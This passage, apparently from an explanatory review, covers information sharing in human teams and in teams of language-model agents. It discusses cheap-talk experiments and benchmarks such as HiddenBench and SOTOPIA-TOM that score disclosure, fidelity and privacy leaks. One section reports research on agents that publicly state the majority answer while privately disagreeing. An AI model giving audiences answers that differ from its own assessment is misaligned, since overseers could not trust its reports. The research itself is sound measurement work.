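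If the owner used the manager's figure to set the first product's budget, the manager would inflate it whenever the second product needed more money, to bring the total closer to its ideal level. The owner therefore can't get an honest figure for the first product alone. When the two ideal budgets vary equally and independently, he can get either their total or the difference between them. If he puts weights of 98 and 2 on the two products, either figure is worth 50 to him. A manager who shared his priorities could report on either the first product, which is worth 98 to him, or the second, which is worth 2. He does better with her than with the original manager only if they settle on the first product.

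Lipnowski and Ravid show that in general the speaker's priorities, not the listener's, determine which issues the two can discuss honestly. People in different jobs usually worry about different mistakes, so this result could explain why some information goes unshared in teams whose members trust one another completely.

### Which assumptions fit a working team?

Colleagues can usually check a fact once someone has mentioned it. X can forward the signed report, and her colleagues would soon discover a false claim about it. But they can't check whether she has a report at all. Dye's version of the disclosure model therefore describes how a working team handles an ordinary private fact better than either full unravelling or pure cheap talk does. If the model also includes the effort of explaining and listening, facts can go unshared whether or not members have something to hide.

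Unravelling fits better where everyone knows who should have the information. If a hospital's pharmacist checks every prescription for interactions, a physician can ask for the result, and the pharmacist cannot convincingly avoid answering. Comparing rival reports fits a team in which two members have studied the same problem, such as two engineers who inspected the same bridge.

Cheap talk remains the better model for judgements that colleagues can't verify. For example, a department head who says her project needs ten more weeks knows more about it than her colleagues do and has a reason to exaggerate. If eight weeks would have been enough, they may never find out.

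## Do people reveal as little as the theory predicts?

A department head who overstates how many weeks her project needs is playing something close to the Crawford-Sobel game. When people play that game for money in a laboratory, senders reveal less the further their interests diverge from the receiver's, as the theory predicts. But their messages usually contain more information than any equilibrium allows. Economists call this *over-communication*.

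Dickhaut, McCabe and Mukherji (1995) report an early test in *An Experimental Study of Strategic Information Transmission*. According to Hsieh and Wang's *Cheap Talk Games* (2016), the sender saw one of four numbers and could name a single number or a run of neighbouring ones. The receiver then chose among four actions. As the players' preferences diverged, the action less often matched the number the sender had seen.

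In *Overcommunication in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, Cai and Wang (2006) used the states 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, with nine possible actions, and let senders name any combination of states. Senders again revealed less as their preferences diverged from the receivers', and average payoffs were very close to those in the most informative equilibrium. But senders revealed more about the state than they would in that equilibrium, and receivers relied more on their messages.

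*Numeric vs Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games* cites a 2020 survey by Blume, Lai and Lim for the same two findings, that there is support for the effect of bias but little or none for the partitions. Senders tend to add something to the true number rather than sort states into intervals. They also do this when they can write freely, and Hasani Balyani and colleagues find that language models do it too.

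### What the receiver gains

In *Pinocchio's Pupil*, Wang, Spezio and Camerer (2009) published figures detailed enough to show who benefits from over-communication. In their game, a sender sees a number from 1 to 5, all equally likely, and reports a number from 1 to 5 to a receiver, who then picks a number. She earns 110 points if she matches the true number, 90 if she misses by one and about 57 if she misses by two. The sender's payoff works the same way, except that he earns the most when her pick equals the true number plus b, which is 0, 1 or 2.

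With b = 0, the sender is completely honest in the best equilibrium. With b = 1, he reveals only whether the number is 1 or something higher. With b = 2, he reveals nothing and the receiver always picks 3. In the main design, Caltech students played 45 rounds with changing partners.

| | b = 0 | b = 1 | b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of true number and message | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| Correlation of message and receiver's pick | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
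| Correlation of true number and receiver's pick | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Same, predicted | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.00 |
| Receiver's average points | 101.3 | 86.9 | 80.6 |
| Same, predicted | 110.0 | 91.4 | 80.8 |

At b = 2, the theory predicts that messages carry no information, but they clearly did. Receivers still earned no more than they would have by ignoring every message and picking 3. Senders earned 43 points on average, while the payoff formula would have given them about 49 if receivers had always picked 3. The paper's text describes payoffs at this large bias as higher than predicted, but its table doesn't support that.

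At b = 1, receivers' choices followed the true number less closely than the equilibrium predicts. Their choices varied a good deal for reasons unrelated to the true number, and this cancelled whatever they gained from the messages.

The messages were also less useful than the correlations suggest. Given how senders behaved at b = 2, a receiver's best reply was 2 to any message from 1 to 4 and 3 to a message of 5, so even an ideal receiver could have used the messages only to distinguish a 5 from the rest. The experiment shows that senders said more than the theory predicts, but it is much weaker evidence that receivers learned more.

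### How far ahead senders think

One explanation is that people reason only a few steps ahead. Economists call this *level-k* reasoning, where k is the number of steps a person takes. It starts from a sender who tells the truth and a receiver who believes him. From there, the budget official could keep exaggerating and the decision-maker could keep discounting without end, unless the scale has a maximum. If it stops at 5, everyone eventually says 5.

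The table shows what each kind of sender says when b = 2.

| Steps of reasoning | True number 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| One | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Two | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Three (equilibrium) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A one-step sender tries to deceive the receiver, but anyone who knows his habit can tell when the number is 1 and when it is 2. He reveals more than the theory predicts because he doesn't expect the receiver to see through him.

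Wang and colleagues sorted the 17 senders in their main design by the messages they sent. One was basically truthful, four used one step of strategic reasoning, three used two steps, and four played the equilibrium. Another four behaved as if they knew how receivers actually respond, and one fitted no type.

Several of these patterns imply the same message in many rounds, so messages alone don't fully show which pattern a sender follows. The experimenters therefore tracked the eyes of ten senders. One-step and two-step senders mostly looked longest at the payoffs they would need for their number of steps. All of them concentrated on the row of the payoff table for the true number, spending 3.8 seconds on it and 0.7 on each of the others. A receiver doesn't know which row is the right one, so senders apparently weren't considering the game from her point of view.

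The design may exaggerate this result, since the screen didn't display b and senders had to work it out from the payoffs, for which the true row was an obvious place to look. The experimenters could have used the messages and eye movements together to earn a receiver 98 points at b = 2, about 60% of the possible improvement. The same method achieved only 24% in an earlier version, where the screen displayed b and participants kept the same partners.

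Hsieh and Wang repeated the five-number game with 118 participants in Taiwan and again found over-communication. The same people then played a version with three numbers, and their behaviour came closer to the equilibrium. The share of one-step senders fell from 39% to 25%, while the share of two-step senders rose. Hsieh and Wang attribute this to the simpler game, but everyone played it second, after 20 rounds of practice. In the three-number game with b = 1, two steps of reasoning are enough to reach the equilibrium, compared with three in the five-number game, so the same depth of reasoning brings players closer to it.

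### Is it honesty?

People may also reveal more than the theory predicts because they dislike lying. The usual evidence is Gneezy's 2005 experiment, which had two states, two messages and two actions. Senders lied more often when the lie gained them more or cost the receiver less. People were also less willing to take money from someone by lying than to take the same amount by choosing the allocation themselves.

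Counting true statements can overstate honesty, though. In 2009 Sutter found that a significant proportion of senders in Gneezy's game tried to deceive the receiver by telling the truth, because they expected not to be believed.

The eye-tracking evidence that guilt limits lying is mixed. Senders' pupils widened more when they told bigger lies, which could mean guilt or just hard thinking. At b = 2, senders who looked more at the receiver's payoffs lied more, missing the truth by 0.88 on average compared with 0.71 for the others. If guilt held people back, they should have lied less.

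*Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking* (Lafky, Lai and Lim, 2022) reports an experiment designed to separate honesty from strategy. A sender sees whether a colour is blue or green and may say "blue", "green" or "either". The receiver can then bet on blue, bet on green or play safe. The table gives the sender's points first.

| Colour | Bet on blue | Bet on green | Play safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 80, 80 | 10, 10 | 50, 50 |
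| Green | 30, 10 | 10, 80 | 50, 50 |

In equilibrium the messages reveal nothing, and the receiver plays safe for 50 points. But if a selfish sender expected her to take his words literally, he would say "blue" when the colour is blue and "either" when it's green, because then he wants her to play safe. He would never lie, even though he has no scruples about lying, and his message would always reveal the colour.

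Many senders did roughly this. When the colour was blue, 93% said "blue". When it was green, 53% said "either", 43% lied by saying "blue", and only 4% said "green". The colour was green 92% of the time when the message was "either", and blue 75% of the time when the message was "blue", so the vague message was more informative than the apparently exact one. Receivers averaged 57.6 points, significantly more than 50.

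In an experiment by Lafky and colleagues, senders worked in pairs, and each wrote advice to a partner about what to send and how the receiver would react. The advice showed what senders expected. Given those expectations, 85% of messages were the most profitable ones available. Concern about payoffs appeared in 95% of the advice, and a wish to be truthful in 6%.

The green cases are a better test than the 85% figure, because when the colour is blue an honest sender and a selfish one both say "blue". Only 6% of messages in the green cases were both true and less profitable, given the sender's own expectations, than another message.

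Concern for the receiver's earnings didn't seem to matter either. Senders knew whether a round would count toward the receiver's pay, and they sent true messages in 81% of the rounds that counted and 79% of those that didn't.

Honesty still had some effect. The same people were later asked to report the lower of two dice rolls, with no opponent and more money for higher numbers. Only 28% of the reports were true, and 58% falsely claimed a six. People who reported their dice truthfully had also made true statements about the colour more often than the others (89% against 75%). They differed mainly in using "either" more often, which suggests that some people avoid outright lies but feel no duty to inform.

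The writing may have made people more calculating than usual. Individuals said "green" 17% of the time in a version without partners, and 4% of the time in the paired version. But Lafky and colleagues report that their main conclusions held in both versions. They also report that Wood reached a similar conclusion in 2016, when he estimated both reasoning steps and honesty from an experiment on vague language. Limited strategic reasoning is the better-supported explanation of why messages convey information. A dislike of lying seems to affect which words people choose.

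### What receivers make of words and of silence

Senders who expect to be taken literally are often right. In the colour game, about half of the receivers who heard "either" played safe, which earned them 50 points. Betting on green would have earned them about 74 on average. A receiver who knew what each message meant in practice would have averaged roughly 65 points over the whole game, and actual receivers captured about half of the available gain. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (Lore and Heydari, 2026) cites experiments in which receivers trusted messages too much, but also one in which they trusted them too little.

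When senders can prove what they say, the important mistake is in how receivers interpret silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested the unravelling argument in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* with senders who could reveal or withhold a number but not misstate it. Senders revealed favourable numbers and withheld less favourable ones. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough of silence, and senders anticipated this fairly accurately.

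If a seller's quality can be 1, 2, 3 or 4 and buyers pay 2.2 when he says nothing, sellers with quality 1 or 2 do better to keep quiet. Their average quality is 1.5, so buyers overpay by 0.7. Unravelling stops even though every seller has proof, because buyers don't ask why a seller would hide it, whereas in Dye's model it stops because some sellers have no evidence.

A receiver who doesn't think about the sender's motives takes cheap talk too literally, which gives even selfish senders a reason to reveal more than the theory predicts. She also isn't suspicious enough of silence, which gives senders with checkable bad news a reason to disclose less than predicted.

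### Too much in one laboratory, too little in another

Sender-receiver experiments seem to show that rivals reveal too much, while hidden-profile experiments show that teammates reveal too little. Part of the contradiction arises because the two kinds of study use different benchmarks. In sender-receiver experiments, the benchmark is the equilibrium. At b = 2, equilibrium messages convey effectively no information, so revealing anything counts as too much. Hidden-profile researchers compare groups with what they could do if members pooled all their information.

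The table puts both kinds of experiment on the second scale, showing how much of the possible gain from private information people achieved. For Wang and colleagues' game, the starting point is a receiver who always picks 3. The comparison is only rough because points and correct choices are different units.

| Setting | Without the private information | With all of it | Achieved | Share of possible gain |
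|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender-receiver game, b = 0 | 80.8 points | 110 points | 101.3 points | 70% |
| Same, b = 1 | 80.8 points | 110 points | 86.9 points | 21% |
| Same, b = 2 | 80.8 points | 110 points | 80.6 points | none |
| Evacuation and similar problems (Li and colleagues) | 12.5% correct | 60.4% correct | 38.5% correct | 54% |
| Student president, consensus version (Stasser and Titus) | 25% correct | 83% correct | 24% correct | none |

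By this standard, players with conflicting interests don't reveal too much. At b = 1 they fell short even of the equilibrium, which would have achieved 36%. They seem too candid because they are compared with a prediction that they will reveal almost nothing.

Hidden-profile groups are best compared with the b = 0 game, since neither involves a conflict of interest. In that game people tell each other nearly everything. In Hsieh and Wang's five-number version, only 8 of 245 messages differed from the truth, and in the three-number version none of 542 did. Motives therefore can't explain why hidden-profile groups do so much worse.

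The tasks differ in what the person holding a fact has to work out. The sender in the cheap-talk game sees one number, knows that it matters and that the receiver lacks it, and must send a message about it before he can continue. The receiver knows that he has the number and is waiting for his message. A member of a hidden-profile group has to remember about thirty facts, guess which ones the others lack, and find a moment to bring them up among people who aren't expecting them.

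Toma and Butera's accident investigators worked under conditions between those of the b = 0 game and the student elections. They talked freely, but didn't have to remember their facts or guess which ones the others lacked. The cooperative groups' results were much closer to those of the b = 0 game than to those of the student elections, although the investigators also had a problem they could solve by elimination.

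Staying silent is also easier in a group. The receiver in the colour game could treat "either" as a sign of green because she knew the sender had seen the colour. Y and Z can infer much less from X's silence about b2. The sender-receiver experiments also require the informed person to speak, so a conflict of interest may suppress more information in a meeting than those experiments suggest.

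## How are disclosure and fidelity measured in agent teams?

Researchers who study teams of language-model agents can tell whether a silent agent is leaving out a fact it knew, because they write each agent's briefing and keep every message. They can also ask an agent for its answer without showing it to the others. An observer of a human meeting can't tell what was left out, because they seldom know what each person knew beforehand. Stasser and Titus had only the lists their students wrote of what they remembered.

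Suppose X, Y and Z from the opening example are agents choosing between two pumps, A and B. As before, three shared facts favour A, one favours B, and each agent holds one private fact in B's favour:

- b2 (held by X): B uses less electricity.
- b3 (held by Y): B's warranty runs two years longer than A's.
- b4 (held by Z): B's supplier keeps spare parts in town.

X opens by saying that A is cheaper, which everyone knows, and that B uses less electricity. Y agrees that A is cheaper. In its second message, Y adds that B's warranty is two years *shorter* than A's. Z says only that A looks safer, and all three choose A.

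Two of the three private facts were mentioned, so the disclosure rate is 2/3. Only one of those two was stated correctly, so fidelity is 1/2. Their product, 1/3, is the share of private facts that reached the team intact. Either score alone could mislead. If X had stated b2 and everyone else had stayed silent, fidelity would have been perfect even though the other private facts were never shared.

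### Counting private facts

The disclosure rate is the share of private facts that their holders state. Deciding automatically whether a message states a fact is harder. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, count a fact as disclosed if at least 60% of its content words appear in its holder's message. Content words are, roughly, those that carry meaning, unlike "the" or "of".

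Y's private fact has five content words: "warranty", "runs", "two", "years" and "longer". Y's false statement contains four of them, or 80%, so it counts as disclosure. If Y had said "B is covered for longer", which is true, the message would have contained only one of the five and wouldn't have counted. Word matching can therefore count a distorted fact as disclosed and miss an accurate paraphrase.

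Allusions are also hard to score. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, four agents choose a warehouse for relief supplies, and one agent knows that Central Depot has lost its backup generator. That agent warns against choosing "a warehouse with a damaged generator" but never names the warehouse. Chen and colleagues treat the fact as unstated, although an attentive teammate might have guessed which warehouse it was or asked.

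*First-message disclosure* counts only what holders state in their first message, when teammates still have time to use it. The pump team scores 1/3 because Y mentioned the warranty in its second message. An agent that waits until a colleague asks gets the same low score as one that forgets. When agents speak in a fixed order, the measure still counts the last agent's first message, even though everyone else has already spoken.

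Researchers can also compare private with shared mentions, as Toma and Butera did for their accident investigators. Two of the pump team's four factual statements, or 50%, were about private facts. But a team that stated one private fact and then stopped would score 100%, so reporting the share of private facts mentioned and the share of shared facts mentioned separately is more informative. The pump team mentioned two of its three private facts and one of its four shared ones.

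*Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) scores each message as the discussion proceeds. *Evidence gain* estimates whether a message adds a new fact that bears on the decision. *Redundancy* combines word overlap with a language model's judgement of whether the message repeats what is already public. Y's remark that A is cheaper would score high on redundancy, and Y's false claim about the warranty could score high on evidence gain. The evidence-gain estimate uses only the message, the earlier transcript and the list of options, so it can't show that Y has contradicted its own briefing.

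Disclosure scores from different tasks may not be comparable because they can be percentages of different things. On HiddenBench, Li and colleagues' collection of hidden-profile tasks, Chen and colleagues report the percentage of private *facts* that their holders state. On SplitQA, where two of four agents each hold a paragraph needed to answer a question, they report the percentage of those two *agents* who state their supporting fact. If one agent holds four private facts and states them all, while two others hold one each and state neither, the team has disclosed 67% of its private facts, but only 33% of the agents holding them have disclosed any.

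The percentage of conversations marked for withholding information can stay almost the same even when agents disclose more. Chen and colleagues had a language model mark whole conversations for withholding. It marked 18.5% of conversations before they trained their agents and 18.7% afterwards, although the disclosure rate on HiddenBench rose by five to nine percentage points in each of the three models. The two results are compatible because the withholding figures also cover two other benchmarks, and a conversation with one missing fact can get the same mark as a conversation with three.

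### The right fact, recipient and channel

Some facts are confidential, so more disclosure isn't always better. *SOTOPIA-TOM* (YS, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests groups of three to five agents in 160 workplace scenarios, where they can post publicly or send direct messages. Each agent's briefing lists facts it may share and secrets it must keep. The briefing labels each fact as public or sensitive, and agents should share sensitive facts only by direct message.

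*Disclosure alignment* measures whether agents follow these rules. For each fact, let E be the set of recipient-and-channel pairs through which the agent should pass it on, and A the set it actually used. The score is

|E ∩ A| / |E ∪ A|, or 1 if both sets are empty

An agent scores 1 for sending a sensitive fact by direct message to the right colleague and 0 for posting it publicly. It also scores 1 for each secret it keeps, because E and A are then both empty. The overall score averages over each agent's facts and then over agents. An agent with three facts to share and three secrets to keep therefore scores 0.5 if it says nothing, so the score is not a disclosure rate.

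*Inquiry alignment* is the share of needed facts that an agent requests from the colleague who has them, through the right channel. Facts that colleagues volunteer don't count, so an agent whose colleagues tell it everything unprompted scores zero.

YS and colleagues measure serious leaks with the *critical privacy violation rate*, min(V/P, 1). V is the number of times agents post a secret publicly or reveal a fact to someone who must not learn it, and P is the number of sensitive facts in the scenario. Leaking the same secret twice counts as two violations.

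Their fourth measure, *efficiency*, depends on how early an agent receives the facts it needs:

efficiency = 1 − (median round of receipt − 1) / (last possible round − 1), but never less than 0

The formula treats a fact that never arrives as arriving one round after the last possible round. Because it uses the median arrival round, an agent that needs three facts, gets two in the first round and never gets the third still scores a perfect 1. In a hidden profile, the missing fact could be the one that determines the correct choice.

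The benchmark's overall score is the geometric mean of disclosure alignment, inquiry alignment, efficiency, and one minus the violation rate. A poor result on any one of these lowers the whole score. For example, a team whose members immediately volunteer everything useful and leak nothing would still score zero if nobody asked a question. A low overall score is therefore hard to interpret without its four components.

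YS and colleagues use a language model, GPT-5.2, to judge from the full transcript whether each item was disclosed. An agent has to state the information rather than just mention the topic. For example, saying that the early-termination penalty is 35% of the remaining fees counts, but saying that the team should discuss the early-termination clause does not. The judge also accepts paraphrases and partial or approximate values. It can therefore recognise "B is covered for longer", which word matching misses, but it can also give a vague figure the same credit as an exact one.

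To check the judge, two of the paper's authors reviewed its decisions on 30 transcripts. They agreed with each other on 95.8% of items and found the judge right on 94.7%. These rates are reassuring, but raw agreement can be high partly because many items are easy, such as those where no agent comes close to mentioning the secret.

GPT-5.2 also wrote the scenarios, and some of the agents come from the same family of models, so a judge from another company is a useful check. Gemini 2.5 Pro re-scored 360 transcripts and ranked the combinations of model and prompting method in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.92 (1 would be an identical order). This supports comparisons between models more than the absolute scores, because two judges could rank the models identically even if one gave every model higher scores.

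### Private answers and public ones

An agent can withhold its opinion as well as its facts. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, query each agent separately in every round for its answer and tell it that nobody will see the reply. They compare these private answers with what the agent says publicly.

An agent has an opportunity to dissent when its last private answer differs from the majority of the public answers it can see. If it then publicly states the majority's answer, Mansuri and colleagues count this as withholding:

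withholding rate = times the agent states the majority's answer / opportunities to dissent

They also ask for a new private answer in the same round, and call it *internalisation* if that answer now matches the majority too. The internalisation rate is the chance that this happens when an agent withholds.

The terms "withholding" and "internalising" can be misleading, because an agent that sincerely changes its mind after hearing a good argument counts as doing both, just like one that gives in to pressure. If agents have 40 opportunities to dissent and state the majority's answer in 20 of them, the withholding rate is 50%. But if their private answer also changed to the majority's in 15 of those 20 cases, their public and private answers differed in only 5 of the 40, or 12.5%.

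Some of those mismatches may be chance, because Mansuri and colleagues get the public and private answers from two separate calls to the model, with a setting that lets the same input produce different outputs. They also say they don't claim the private answer is what the model believes. The safest interpretation is that the comparison shows how an agent's answer changes when it has an audience.

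An agent can also withhold dissent after disclosing all its private facts. X told its colleagues that B uses less electricity, which was its only private fact, and still chose A. If X privately preferred B by then, it withheld its dissent.

### What a disclosure is worth

The disclosure rate gives every private fact equal weight. Chen and colleagues instead measure how much a fact helps the listeners identify the right option. In their task, agents choose among four options, each rated −1, 0 or +1 on five attributes. The best option has the highest total, and each agent sees only some of the ratings.

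A program considers every complete table that fits what an agent has read and heard, leaving out those with a tie for first place. The share in which a given option comes out best is the probability that a perfect reasoner with the agent's information would give that option. *Team surprisal* adds up how far all the agents are from certainty about the right one:

team surprisal = −Σ log₂ P(right option, given what agent i has read and heard)

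An agent that gives the right option a probability of 1/4 adds 2 bits to this total, one that gives it 1/2 adds 1 bit, and one that is certain of it adds nothing. A message's value is the amount by which it reduces the total. If a rating raises the probability of the right option from 1/4 to 1/2 for two listeners, its value is 2 bits, one for each listener. A listener who already knows the rating adds nothing to that value.

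The pump example gives the same numbers if each agent knows that there are seven facts and considers each unseen fact equally likely to favour A or B. Each agent starts with three facts for A and two for B, and has not seen the other two. B wins only if both unseen facts favour it, which has probability 1/4.

| Stage | P(B is better) for X | For Y | For Z | Team surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the discussion | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 6 bits |
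| X states b2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 4 bits |
| Y then states b3 correctly | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 bits |
| Z then states b4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 bits |
| Y instead says that the warranty is shorter | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 27.6 bits |

In the last row, X and Z treat Y's error as a fourth point for A, which would make B's victory impossible. An outcome with zero probability has infinite surprisal, so Chen and colleagues set a minimum probability of 1 in 10,000, which caps each agent's surprisal at about 13.3 bits. The 27.6 bits reflect serious harm from Y's error, but the exact figure depends on the cap. With a minimum of 1 in a million, it would be 40.9 bits.

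A true statement can also have a negative value. If the best option has one poor rating and several good ones, an agent that reports the poor rating first temporarily makes that option look worse. When facts matter only in combination, like the truck and the fire in Li and colleagues' evacuation task, whichever agent speaks second gets most of the credit, though both facts were necessary.

Chen and colleagues similarly value a question by how much a truthful answer would reduce surprisal. Unlike inquiry alignment, this measure gives a low score to a well-directed question about something unimportant.

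Team surprisal describes what a perfect reasoner could conclude from the messages, which may be more than the agents do conclude. It also requires a task in which a program can list every possible state of affairs, as it can for the rating table but not for an evacuation problem written in ordinary prose.

### True statements and recoverable information

Chen and colleagues also use the rating table to check fidelity. They extract each rating claimed in a message and compare it with the true table, then with what the speaker has read or heard. The two comparisons can give different results.

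| | The claim is true | The claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker's information supports it | Accurate report | Faithful repetition of somebody else's error |
| The speaker's information doesn't support it | Lucky guess | Misreport or invention |

If X now tells a fourth colleague that B has the shorter warranty, the statement is false, but X has passed on exactly what it heard. Checking the statement only against the truth would count Y's mistake against X. Fidelity concerns what the sender knows, so comparing the statement with what X knew is a better test.

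Neither comparison measures how much a receiver could work out from a message. Suppose a sender observes a number between 0 and 1 and always reports it with a bias of +0.12, so that 0.30 becomes 0.42. The sender's literal accuracy is zero, but a receiver who knows the bias can subtract it and recover the exact number.

A message can contain both a false claim and the data needed to correct it. In another task that Chen and colleagues use, four agents each hold four words and must count how often "delta" occurs among all sixteen. One agent reports that it has none, although it has two. But it also lists its words, so a teammate spots the error and the team gets the right total. For this task, Chen and colleagues therefore record how many agents list all their own data and how many messages give only a result.

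Hasani Balyani and colleagues measure recoverable information in their version of the Crawford-Sobel game. They collect 200 messages from a model in each condition, along with the state that the model saw each time. A statistical *decoder* learns from four fifths of these pairs to estimate the state from the message, and they test it on the remaining fifth, rotating until they have tested every message. They then sort the true states and the decoder's estimates into 20 equal bins and compute

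normalised mutual information = I(state; estimate) / H(state)

H is the uncertainty about which bin the state is in, and I is how much of that uncertainty the estimate removes. The ratio is 1 if the estimate always identifies the bin and 0 if it reveals nothing about it. With 20 equally likely bins, H is log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits. A sender who says only "low" or "high", with the boundary in the middle, conveys one bit and scores 0.23. The most informative equilibrium for a bias of 0.04 has four intervals and scores 0.33.

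The score doesn't depend on how far off a wrong estimate is. It also measures what a listener could learn after studying many of the sender's messages, but a colleague in a meeting may hear only one. In the pump example, nobody could tell from Y's single remark whether Y always reverses the facts about warranties, so the fidelity of 1/2 can refer only to literal accuracy.

The same researchers also estimate the number of *intervals* a sender distinguishes. They sort the decoder's estimates by the true state, fit a staircase to them, and count each step as one interval. Adding steps always improves the fit, so the method penalizes each one.

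The penalty that Hasani Balyani and colleagues first used was too large. The estimates lie between 0 and 1, so the total squared error across 200 of them is only about 17, while each interval added 5.3. For a sender who used seven intervals perfectly, the penalty would have been 37, and the method would have selected a worse fit with two intervals. It could never have found more than two. They corrected this by dividing the squared error by a separate estimate of the noise. They then checked that the method found the right number of intervals, give or take one, for an artificial sender that follows the equilibrium, and only one for a sender that babbles.

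Even the corrected count can miss a narrow interval, such as the lowest one at a bias of 0.04, which contains only about two of the 200 states.

### A decoder that misread the messages

A more serious error came from the decoder, which took the first number in each message and converted it into an estimate of the state with a single linear formula. This works if every message is a bare number such as 0.42, but some models began to answer in other forms when Hasani Balyani and colleagues told them how many intervals the equilibrium has.

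A message could name an interval, such as "Interval 7", or give a range for the state, such as 0.51 to 0.74. The decoder read the first as 7 and the second as 0.51, and put both numbers on the same scale. With a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 correctly stated the boundaries of the seven equilibrium intervals in 80% of its messages, but the analysis classed it as distinguishing only two intervals.

| GPT-5.5, bias 0.01 | Intervals | Normalised mutual information |
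|---|---|---|
| Original decoder | 2 | 0.170 |
| Corrected decoder | 6 | 0.540 |
| Most informative equilibrium | 7 | 0.529 |

The corrected decoder converts a stated interval to its midpoint and applies the straight-line formula to a stated value. For a bare label such as "Interval 7", it uses the average of the states in which the sender gave that label.

Hasani Balyani and colleagues also added a check that needs no decoder. A program extracts any interval stated in a message and tests whether its boundaries match those of an equilibrium interval to within 0.005, and whether the true state lies inside it. This check can't measure everything a message conveys, but it would have immediately exposed the original error, which the decoder's diagnostics did not reveal because the analysis was internally consistent.

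Another decoder, kept for comparison, converts each message into an *embedding*, a numerical summary of its meaning. Embeddings don't preserve the value of a number such as 0.0592, so this decoder scored nearly complete disclosure as babbling. A low score for recoverable information may therefore mean only that the decoder couldn't extract the information from the messages.

### Whether the team uses what it hears

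Researchers usually measure uptake by subtracting accuracy before discussion from accuracy after it, a difference Mansuri and colleagues call the *gain from discussion*. To compare tasks of different difficulty, researchers can divide this gain by the gap between accuracy before discussion and accuracy with the full profile. The result is the share of the possible gain that a group achieved, which was 54% for Li and colleagues' human groups. The pump team scores zero because nobody chose B before or after the discussion. But a measure based only on final choices misses that X's fact about electricity moved Y from preferring A to being undecided.

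Mansuri and colleagues report two further rates to separate poor disclosure from poor uptake. The *evidence pooling rate* is the share of rounds in which the evidence agents have shared is enough to determine the answer. The *evidence utilisation rate* is the probability that the team answers correctly in those rounds. If the shared evidence is sufficient in 40% of rounds and the team answers correctly in 75% of those, its accuracy will be about 30%, provided it almost never succeeds without enough evidence.

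Chen and colleagues measure each agent's uptake by asking it privately for its choice and for each option's total rating. If an agent learns of a +1 rating it didn't know about, its total for that option should rise by one. The correct total includes whatever the agent has heard, even if another agent made a mistake. In the pump example, X and Z would do well on this test for adding Y's false claim to their counts, even though doing so left them more firmly in favour of the wrong pump.

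Results can also depend on whether the members or the team are scored. Li and colleagues averaged the accuracy of individual people, whereas Mansuri and colleagues took the team's most common answer and counted a tie as wrong. Suppose the number of correct agents in a team of four rises from one to two, and the other two choose the same wrong option. Average accuracy doubles from 25% to 50%, but the team's score stays at zero because the vote is tied.

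Babu and colleagues report that teams with divided information were sometimes more accurate than agents with the full profile, when a separate program chose who should speak and what kind of contribution to ask for. Accuracy with the full profile is therefore not a strict upper limit, and the share of possible gain can exceed 100%.

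## Do teams of language-model agents pool what they hold?

Teams of language-model agents mostly fail to pool their private facts when left to talk among themselves. The clearest evidence comes from HiddenBench, a collection of 65 hidden-profile tasks by Li and colleagues. Across 15 models, agents chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussing a task with the facts divided among them, compared with 80.7% for single agents given all the facts.

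Li and colleagues wrote three of the tasks by hand, including the evacuation problem, and adapted five from experiments with people. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, wrote the other 57. They instructed it to make the shared facts favour a wrong option, ensure that no single private fact changed this, and leave only one defensible option once all the facts were known. They then gave each of its 200 candidate tasks to GPT-4.1 agents ten times, without discussion. They kept a task only if agents with all the facts were right at least 80% of the time and agents with only their own facts were right at most 20%.

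GPT-4.1 also had to write tasks in which every private fact was necessary, so these tasks require fuller disclosure than the Stasser and Titus example, in which half the private facts were enough. If each of four agents independently states its private fact with probability 0.7, an agent hears all three facts it lacks only 34% of the time. However, the filter never tested whether a task could be solved with one fact missing, so some tasks may be easier than intended.

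During the discussion, agents take turns reading the earlier messages and replying in one or two sentences. Before the discussion, the models were right between 8% and 22% of the time. This is worse than random guessing, which would be right up to a third of the time because every generated task has at least three options. On average, discussion raised accuracy from well below chance to about chance. Some of that gain may come from agents losing confidence in the misleading option without finding out what was wrong with it.

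The models differed widely. Gemini-2.5-Pro's score rose from 21.7% before discussion to 67.1% after. It scored 98.1% when it had all the facts, so discussion achieved 59% of the possible gain. Gemini-2.5-Flash reached 55.0%. GPT-5-Nano did no better after discussion than before, and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning ended 75 percentage points below its score with all the facts. Models that reasoned well from a complete set of facts did not reliably assemble one through discussion.

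On the three handwritten tasks, both GPT-4.1 and people did worse after discussing divided facts than when they had all the facts. GPT-4.1 did better than people with all the facts (73.3% against 60.4%) but worse after discussing divided facts (23.3% against 38.5%).

### More talk, different instructions and larger groups

Li and colleagues tested whether longer discussions help, using GPT-4.1 on three tasks. Accuracy was 10.8% after 5 rounds, 20.0% after 10, 23.3% after 15 and 13.3% after 20. Li and colleagues suggest that long discussions reinforce a wrong consensus. But the final drop could easily be chance, given so few tasks and reported margins of about 7 points at 15 rounds and 3 points at 20.

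Instructions made more difference.

| What GPT-4.1 agents were told | Correct after discussion |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 23.3% |
| Reason step by step | 22.2% |
| Be cooperative | 20.0% |
| Members' information differs | 36.7% |
| Share all your information | 46.7% |
| For comparison: all the facts from the start, no discussion | 73.3% |

Li and colleagues emphasize that no instruction fully closed the gap. Asking agents to share everything still closed nearly half of it, even though the standard prompt also asked for only one or two sentences per turn. At that length, an agent in the evacuation problem would need several turns to state its eight facts.

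Larger groups usually gained less from talking.

| Agents | Tasks | Correct before discussion | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 16.7% | 51.4% |
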